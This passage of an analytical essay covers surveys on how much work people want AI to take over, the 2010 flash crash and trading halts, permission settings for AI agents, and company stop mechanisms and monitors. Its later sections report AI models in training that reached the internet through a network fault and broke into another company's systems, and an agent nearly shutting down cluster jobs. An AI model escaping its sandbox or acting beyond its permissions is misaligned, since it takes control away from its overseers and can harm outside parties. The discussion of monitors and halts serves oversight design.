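People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it. After adjustment for other factors, each extra point of worry on a five-point scale went with wanting 0.077 points less automation. The difference between no worry and extreme worry was therefore only about 0.3 points, compared with about 1.9 points between the lowest and highest trust in the AI. This comparison may understate the importance of fulfilment, because the analysis also adjusted for how far people wanted AI to take the lead. People who want to keep a task because they enjoy it would probably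 also want AI to lead less, so the adjustment may remove part of the effect.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that participants often wanted AI to do much of the work while a person kept oversight or the final say. One participant, for example, wanted the AI to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Yet people explicitly reserved a right to review, approve, choose or override in only 8.8% of the usable written answers. They asked for help or collaboration in two-thirds of the answers, and for the AI to do the task itself in nearly half. The 8.8% is probably too low, because some people may have taken approval for granted and not mentioned it. The question also went only to people who wanted some AI involvement in the task, which excluded anyone who wanted to do all of it themselves. Even so, the written answers are weak evidence that most people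 insist on the final say.

### Letting AI act and letting it decide

Final authority is easier to study where people already use AI tools every day. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 software developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI in their work. They sorted 1,535 answers into five levels of AI involvement. At the first level, AI has no role, and at the second it only makes suggestions. At the third, its work takes effect after the developer approves it. At the fourth, it decides and acts unless the developer stops it, and at the fifth it works with almost no human involvement.

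Developers first let AI act at the third level and first let it decide at the fourth. The move from the third to the fourth is the step from approval to veto on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. About 74% of answers were at or below the third level.

Choudhuri and colleagues then examined which factors made developers more or less likely to take each step. The table shows how the odds changed when a factor rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ. Starred figures are statistically significant.

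| Factor | Odds of letting AI act | Odds of letting AI decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability: feeling responsible for the outcome | 18% lower* | 9% lower |
| Identity: enjoying the task and identifying with it | 11% lower | 22% lower* |
| Demand: mental effort the task takes | 3% lower | 20% higher* |
| Experience with AI tools | 27% higher | 29% higher* |

These effects are modest. A developer with a 26% chance of letting AI decide would have about a 22% chance if the task mattered one standard deviation more to their identity, and about a 30% chance if it were one standard deviation more demanding.

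Accountability makes developers reluctant to let AI produce the work at all. One explained that approving a piece of code "puts my name on it". Identity matters more once AI is already doing the work, because a developer who cares about a task can accept AI's draft and still want to judge it. Choudhuri and colleagues treat these as two separate barriers, with accountability limiting what developers let AI do and identity limiting what they let it decide. But in their figures, both factors go with less willingness to hand over either step, and the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that each factor might matter about equally at both.

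People with too much work may hand over even tasks they would like to keep. One developer wrote, "As much as I love coding, there is simply too much work". An employer who saw only that developers were handing over more decisions might wrongly conclude that they no longer cared about making them.

Developers accepted much less automation in mentoring, communication and learning than in writing code, and somewhat more in testing and review. But the type of task, the developers' feelings about it and their general traits together explained only about 7% of the variation in their answers. Adding stable differences between individual developers raised this to 49%. People should have a choice because two people with the same task and similar feelings about it may want quite different levels of automation.

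### Meaningful and pointless tasks

People care most about losing work they find meaningful, but the same job can contain both meaningful and tedious tasks. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers to rate 171 tasks on five statements, such as whether the task felt pointless and whether anything important would change if they stopped doing it. Workers' desire to have AI do a task was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in its pointlessness score. They also thought more pointless tasks needed less human involvement.

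A task that feels pointless may still be important. One nurse rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful, but recording patients' information and vital signs as less meaningful. The next nurse on duty may depend on those records to notice that a patient is getting worse. Ghia and colleagues accept that such tasks can serve compliance or accountability, and recommend automating them only if AI can do them reliably.

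The tasks AI takes over may not be the ones workers want to give up. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that workers associated happiness and freedom in how they did the work more with tasks AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up than with tasks it was less likely to affect. The reverse was true of emotional awareness and personal relationships.

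Ranjit and colleagues got this result by having a language model imitate the workers' ratings for thousands more tasks. With only people's ratings, most of the differences remained, but the finding that AI affects more creative tasks did not. The differences are also small, since the team counted anything above a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. And AI that speeds up an enjoyable task may leave its best parts to the worker. This study and the one on pointless tasks seem to have used the same 202 workers, so neither independently confirms the other.

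### Stated wishes and actual choices

Participants in the experiments on control gave up real money, while people in the surveys could state a preference without paying for it. Wheeler and colleagues did ask what people would pay for an automated version of each task, and the typical answer was $10 for a single use. But 29% of answers were zero and one was $200,000, which shows how loosely people can answer when they won't have to pay.

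Shao and colleagues compared workers' wishes for automation with the use of Claude, an AI chatbot. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude's use in December 2024 and January 2025. This shows that what people use is a poor guide to what they want, and vice versa. The low share doesn't prove that the wishes were insincere, because workers may have wanted help that the chatbot couldn't provide, their employers may not have allowed it, or some of the occupations may employ few people.

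Preferences also seem to shift with experience. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, and Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers with more AI experience were more willing to let it decide. These surveys questioned people only once, so they can't show whether the experience or the preference came first. People who dislike handing over control may avoid the tools. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey have better evidence that experience changes preferences, because participants who had been free to adjust a model's forecasts were more willing to choose a model later.

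A preference formed after long use of a machine isn't necessarily wiser than an earlier one. Someone who has let a machine do a task for a year may prefer it because their own skill has faded, a loss Bainbridge warned about in plant operators. Choudhuri and colleagues likewise fear that if AI takes over the simple work junior developers learn from, those developers may never discover whether they would have enjoyed the harder work, and may be unable to judge what the AI produces.

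The samples probably make people look more willing to delegate than they are. Wheeler and colleagues recruited only adults who had used AI, and 62% of them felt positive about it. Microsoft sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them. Choudhuri and colleagues also dropped 412 developers whose written answers had no real content, and used three AI models to infer the accepted levels from the remaining answers. Two researchers who checked a sample agreed closely with the models, but a developer who forgot to mention approval could still be assigned too high a level. The surveys would probably have found more tasks that people want to keep if people who avoid AI had taken part.

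### When other people bear the risk

None of these surveys asked the patients, customers or students whom the work serves. Wheeler and colleagues did ask respondents how much each activity affected people they cared about, but the answers didn't predict how much automation respondents wanted. People can therefore sincerely want to keep a task without considering those who depend on it.

The expected-value calculation can hide this conflict. In the earlier example, which counted a false activation as a loss of 50 units, the machine did better than the person by 0.82 units per occasion. If a worker values doing the task at 1 unit each time, the total is higher when the worker does it. Over 10,000 occasions, the worker gains 10,000 units of satisfaction and other people lose 8,200. They suffer fewer false activations than they would with the machine, but 28 more of them get no help when they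 need it.

Adding these amounts together lets the worker's enjoyment offset someone else's injury, which the injured person never agreed to. When other people bear a serious risk, V should count for little, unless those people have accepted the risk or the two options are about equally safe. A cyclist can reasonably accept more falls for the pleasure of balancing unaided, but a surgeon's enjoyment of operating by hand doesn't justify more patient deaths.

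Wanting control can also mean wanting power over others, so how strongly people want it doesn't show whether they should have it. In the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, the project affected the agent's earnings too, so principals were paying to keep a decision about someone else's money. Bartling and colleagues also quote Adam Smith, who thought in the 1760s that slaveholders who governed themselves would never free their slaves, because they loved "domination and authority".

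A worker's reasons for wanting to keep a task may deserve weight even when V does not. A doctor who wants to keep reading scans may be right that the software misses unusual cases, or may need the practice to catch its errors. Those are claims about error rates, which concern the patients as much as the doctor, and the hospital can test them by comparing the doctor, the software and the two together. If the software does better alone and the doctor's practice adds no safety, only the doctor's preference remains, and the patients' interests should come first.

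People affected by a decision may also want control over it, and they have a stronger claim to it than the worker does. A patient with a pain pump has more reason to hold the button than the nurse does. Wheeler and colleagues found the least enthusiasm for AI in mental health, where respondents were picturing help for themselves. Someone in distress who wants to talk to a person can't get that from a program, even if its advice is equally good.

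Accountability gives workers another legitimate reason to want control. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. Doctors could disregard the software's suggestions and made the final decision themselves. Bank employees had to tell customers about loan decisions that software had made, and explain them. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, but it is clearly unfair to make employees answer for decisions they didn't make. Customers might still be better off with the software if it judges loans more accurately and consistently than the staff. In that case the bank can let the software decide, but the bank itself should answer for refusals and let customers appeal to someone with the power to change them.

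## Trading halts and AI agents

A bank customer has time to appeal against a refused loan, but trading software can make thousands of trades before anyone checks one, and an AI agent can run commands faster than its user can read them. People can still arrange for such software to stop automatically when something looks wrong, which gives them time to decide what to do.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

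On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points. It recovered quickly and closed down 348 points, according to a MarketWatch summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), came from the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market.

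The trouble began with E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. Prices had already been falling that day when, at 2:32 p.m., a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

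Selling in proportion to volume normally keeps a large order from swamping the market. But volume also rises when short-term traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If each contract the program sold changed hands 12 times within a minute, those trades would add 12 contracts to the volume, and the program would sell 12 × 0.09 = 1.08 contracts in the next minute. Each round of selling would be bigger than the last. A minimum price set in advance would have stopped this cycle.

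FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the official figures for the next 13 minutes. The program sold about 35,000 contracts. Long-term investors as a whole sold about 80,000 and bought about 50,000, so the other 30,000 went to traders who mostly didn't want to keep them.

At 2:45:28 the price fell by 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. Duffy (2010), the chairman of CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, told the Senate that this fall set off an automatic five-second pause. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't carry any out (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51 because nobody had stopped it.

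Shares kept falling for longer. Many trading firms had set their own systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm's stop was sensible, but together they removed most of the buyers. The only bids left for some sell orders were placeholders of a penny, which nobody had expected to use. According to the official report, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled these trades but let smaller losses stand, so an investor who had sold at half price got nothing back.

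CME Group credits its five-second pause with helping the market recover. Futures and shares had fallen almost in step until the pause, when futures stopped falling and shares continued to fall. The comparison is good evidence, though it comes from a company defending its own system, and the market might have rebounded from such an abrupt fall anyway. The pause probably helped by giving trading programs time to send new bids, which let buyers' orders build up. Human thought probably played little part, since five seconds is hardly enough for a fund manager to reconsider a sale.

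### Price limits and pauses today

The SEC began a trial of trading pauses in individual stocks in June 2010. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the system the agency approved two years later, limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a moving band of prices.

For a large company's shares, the band normally extends 5% above and below the average price of the past five minutes. Smaller companies and very cheap shares have wider bands. If the average is $100, no exchange may carry out a trade below $95 or above $105. When the lowest asking price drops to $95, a 15-second countdown begins. If buyers take up all the offers at that price in time, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the shares pauses trading on every exchange for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction, which collects orders and matches as many as possible at a single price.

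Like the longer delay in a modern defibrillator, the countdown allows time for the problem to end by itself, as some sudden price falls do. But a slow fall may never start the countdown. If a stock loses 1% a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5% above its current price, so the price stays inside the band. At that rate, the stock loses about a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause.

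A second set of rules stops the whole stock market according to how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The first two halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. Neither set of rules requires people to approve the halt or the restart. People only decide which orders to place, change or withdraw during the halt.

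### Do halts calm sellers or hurry them?

A pause gives buyers time to notice a low price and find the money to buy. But the prospect of a pause may also give sellers a reason to hurry. Someone who expects trading to halt after a 7% fall, and needs to sell today, will want to sell when the market has fallen 6%. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the limit seems to pull the price towards it.

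In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall in its main index of large companies and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On January 7 the market hit the first limit soon after opening. When trading resumed, it fell to the second limit within minutes, and trading ended for the day less than half an hour after it had begun. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. Prices might have fallen that far without any limit, but the design made a rush to sell likely, because after the first halt a further fall of just two percentage points would prevent anyone from selling until the next day.

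The American limits are further apart, at 7% and 13%. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and the market didn't fall as far as 13% on any of them. This is evidence against a strong magnet effect between the two limits, but it doesn't show whether people sold faster as the market approached 7%. The halts didn't reliably reverse the falls either, since the index closed more than 7% down on three of the four days.

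A different problem arose on August 24, 2015. Exchange-traded funds hold a collection of shares, and investors trade the fund itself like a share. Its price normally stays close to the value of its holdings, because traders buy the fund when it costs less than its holdings and sell the holdings. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that safeguards against extreme selling kept nearly half of the shares these funds held from opening on time on the New York Stock Exchange. Traders then had trouble judging what the funds were worth. Fund prices plunged, and limit up-limit down triggered 1,278 trading pauses. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC, said some of these products seemed to have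 traded well below the value of their holdings.

Delayed openings can't fully explain the day's price swings, because a large fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly even though every Nasdaq stock had opened on schedule, and about 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause. In an industry survey described in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, fund providers, traders and exchange officials agreed that the rules should change but disagreed on how. Still, the day gives a good reason to halt closely linked investments together, because pausing either a fund or the shares it holds while the other keeps trading leaves traders guessing about prices.

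### Permission settings for AI agents

An exchange can pause all trading at once, but the user of an AI agent has to decide how much one program may do. An agent that writes software might read hundreds of files in a session, edit some of them, run commands and contact outside services. There are four main ways to control what it does.

| Setting | What the agent does | If the user isn't paying attention |
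|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Waits for consent each time | Work stops |
| Approval of risky actions | Waits only when a rule or another program classes the action as risky | Risky work stops, but a misclassified action goes ahead |
| Veto | Announces an action, waits a set time, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| Preset limits | Acts freely within limits, such as one folder or a weekly budget | Anything within the limits goes ahead |

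The best setting depends largely on whether someone can undo the action and whom it affects.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Whom does it affect? | A reasonable setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Nothing to undo, unless the contents leave the computer | Usually the user | Preset limits on which folders it may open |
| Editing a draft | Yes, from a saved version | Usually the user | Preset limits, with automatic saving |
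| Sending money | Often not | The user and the recipient | Approval, or a budget for small payments |
| Deleting a database | Only from a working backup | Everyone who relies on it | Approval, and a delay before the data disappear |

The same kind of action can be safe or risky depending on the circumstances. Reading a file of passwords is harmless until the agent pastes them into a public website. Software developers constantly send their code to shared storage, which is routine if the storage is private but a serious leak if it isn't. An agent's budget needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment, just as a pain pump has both a lockout and a four-hour limit. Otherwise, an agent that may spend $50 at a time without approval could spend $1,000 in 20 payments.

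Designers can also make an action easier to undo. If a company keeps deleted databases for 30 days, a person has that long to notice and reverse a mistaken deletion, instead of having to catch it before approving it. For many actions, this would improve safety more than another request for approval.

Checking actions one by one works less well when an agent runs for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company added a monitor that follows all of an agent's work, because steps that look harmless separately may add up to something the user never wanted. The monitor can pause a session and show the user why.

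### How users answer approval requests

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users who tired of the requests could confine the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer, which took work to set up, or turn off the requests.

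Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking, and almost all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

Users who still saw the requests approved 97% of them. This alone doesn't show that people had stopped reading, because 97% of the commands may have been harmless. To test whether people were reading, Anthropic ran sessions with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that did nothing if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what.

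| Who stopped the dangerous command | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and an automatic checker | 137 |
| Only the checker | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the checker stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 89.6%, so human approval would have added almost nothing to the checker. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

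If one command in a thousand is dangerous and each request takes five seconds to answer, people would spend 139 hours answering requests for 100,000 commands. They would stop about 14 of the 100 dangerous ones, which is roughly ten hours of work for each one stopped.

Paid testers working on somebody else's code have less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk, so they may have been unusually careless. Anthropic also didn't report how often the checker blocked harmless commands in this experiment, and counting only the harmful commands that got through favours a checker that blocks too much. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. This supports the experiment's result, but users had chosen their own settings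 and probably used the two settings for different work.

People look harder at bigger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A user may reject a safe plan just because they prefer another approach. Plans come up less often than commands, are easier to understand, and let the user influence many later actions at once. Asking people to approve plans and leaving most commands to an automatic check therefore gives them more control than asking about every command.

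Experience also changes how people supervise AI agents. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints an Anthropic study from February 2026 that attributes the change to growing trust and to users adjusting the settings to their taste. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, a wiki about AI, new users automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for beginners.

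The two trends are compatible. Users who approve each command can refuse a bad one, but once they switch approval off, they have to interrupt the agent instead. Experienced users may also be better at spotting when the agent has gone wrong, although people who found it frustrating may have given up long before their 750th session. Users also have to be watching to interrupt. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, but the very longest turns had grown from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes by January 2026, beyond Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display.

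Anthropic made the automatic checker the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. It blocks commands that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, and Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, stay blocked even if the user wants them, unless the user changes modes or runs the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. In one case at Anthropic, the checker stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of chips.

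### Stopping a model inside the company

A user can close an agent's window, but a company training new models may have thousands of agents running, most of them unwatched. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's precautions, including a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system covers training, testing and data processing.

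Each job has to request the model's output repeatedly as it works. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an order to stop marks the job as ended, and the software that runs the model then refuses the job's next request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs, so a badly written program can't prevent the stop.

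A research job can usually wait, so if Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no more output until it is working again. Auto GCAS, by contrast, does not take control of the fighter in uncertain cases, because a needless pull-up can kill a pilot.

But stopping an agent can do harm. An agent halted while moving records between two databases could leave half of them in each, and a program it has already started may keep running, as the fund manager's program did in 2010. Agents that change real systems therefore need to work in steps that either finish or leave everything as it was.

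### Who gives the order?

At OpenAI, either a person or a program can stop a training job. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model being trained and, depending on the risk, alerts staff or pauses the job. If it detects that the model being trained has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

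Less clear-cut alarms go to people. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI says that if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

An expected-value calculation shows why that is sensible. Suppose a needless pause costs $100,000 in lost work and a real breach would do $10 million of harm. If p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, pausing is worthwhile when

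p × 10,000,000 > (1 − p) × 100,000

or when p is more than about 1%. Staff who waited until they were fairly sure of a breach would stop far too late. These figures are invented, and a company may set its own threshold too high because it pays for every false stop, while outsiders share the harm from a missed one.

An incident on September 20 showed how slow the human part can be. 日本時事新聞 reports that an agent training on search tasks exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the job did not stop for another two and a half hours. Cutting 35 seconds from the stopping mechanism would have saved less than half of one percent of that time. Pausing the job automatically after 30 minutes, unless someone had cleared the alert, would have saved two hours.

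### The cost of a stop and the right to restart

After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers to the internet. It had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after a model being tested broke into another company's systems. OpenAI wrote in August that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output.

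Mistakenly stopping one job for half an hour does much less harm than mistakenly stopping every job. This gives a company good reason to make it possible to stop jobs individually, since staff will hesitate to act on a doubtful alarm if they can only shut down everything.

A stock exchange can restart trading after a set time because the pause may solve the problem by giving new buyers time to place orders. Waiting doesn't repair a network fault or change how a model tends to behave. MCAS shows the danger of an automatic restart, since it kept reactivating while its sensor readings were still wrong. After the summer break-in, OpenAI reviewed the paused jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and some needed changes first.

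In an ordinary session with OpenAI's long-running agent, the user may let the work continue after a false alarm. This is reasonable when the user understands the task and would bear most of the harm from a mistake. A researcher waiting for the results of a training run is less well placed to judge, because an early restart benefits the researcher while the risk may fall on people outside the company. Someone with no stake in the schedule should decide whether to restart the run, and should know why it stopped and what has changed since. OpenAI has an internal safety advisory group that may review decisions at each stage of a model's development, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees those decisions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run of their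 most advanced models.
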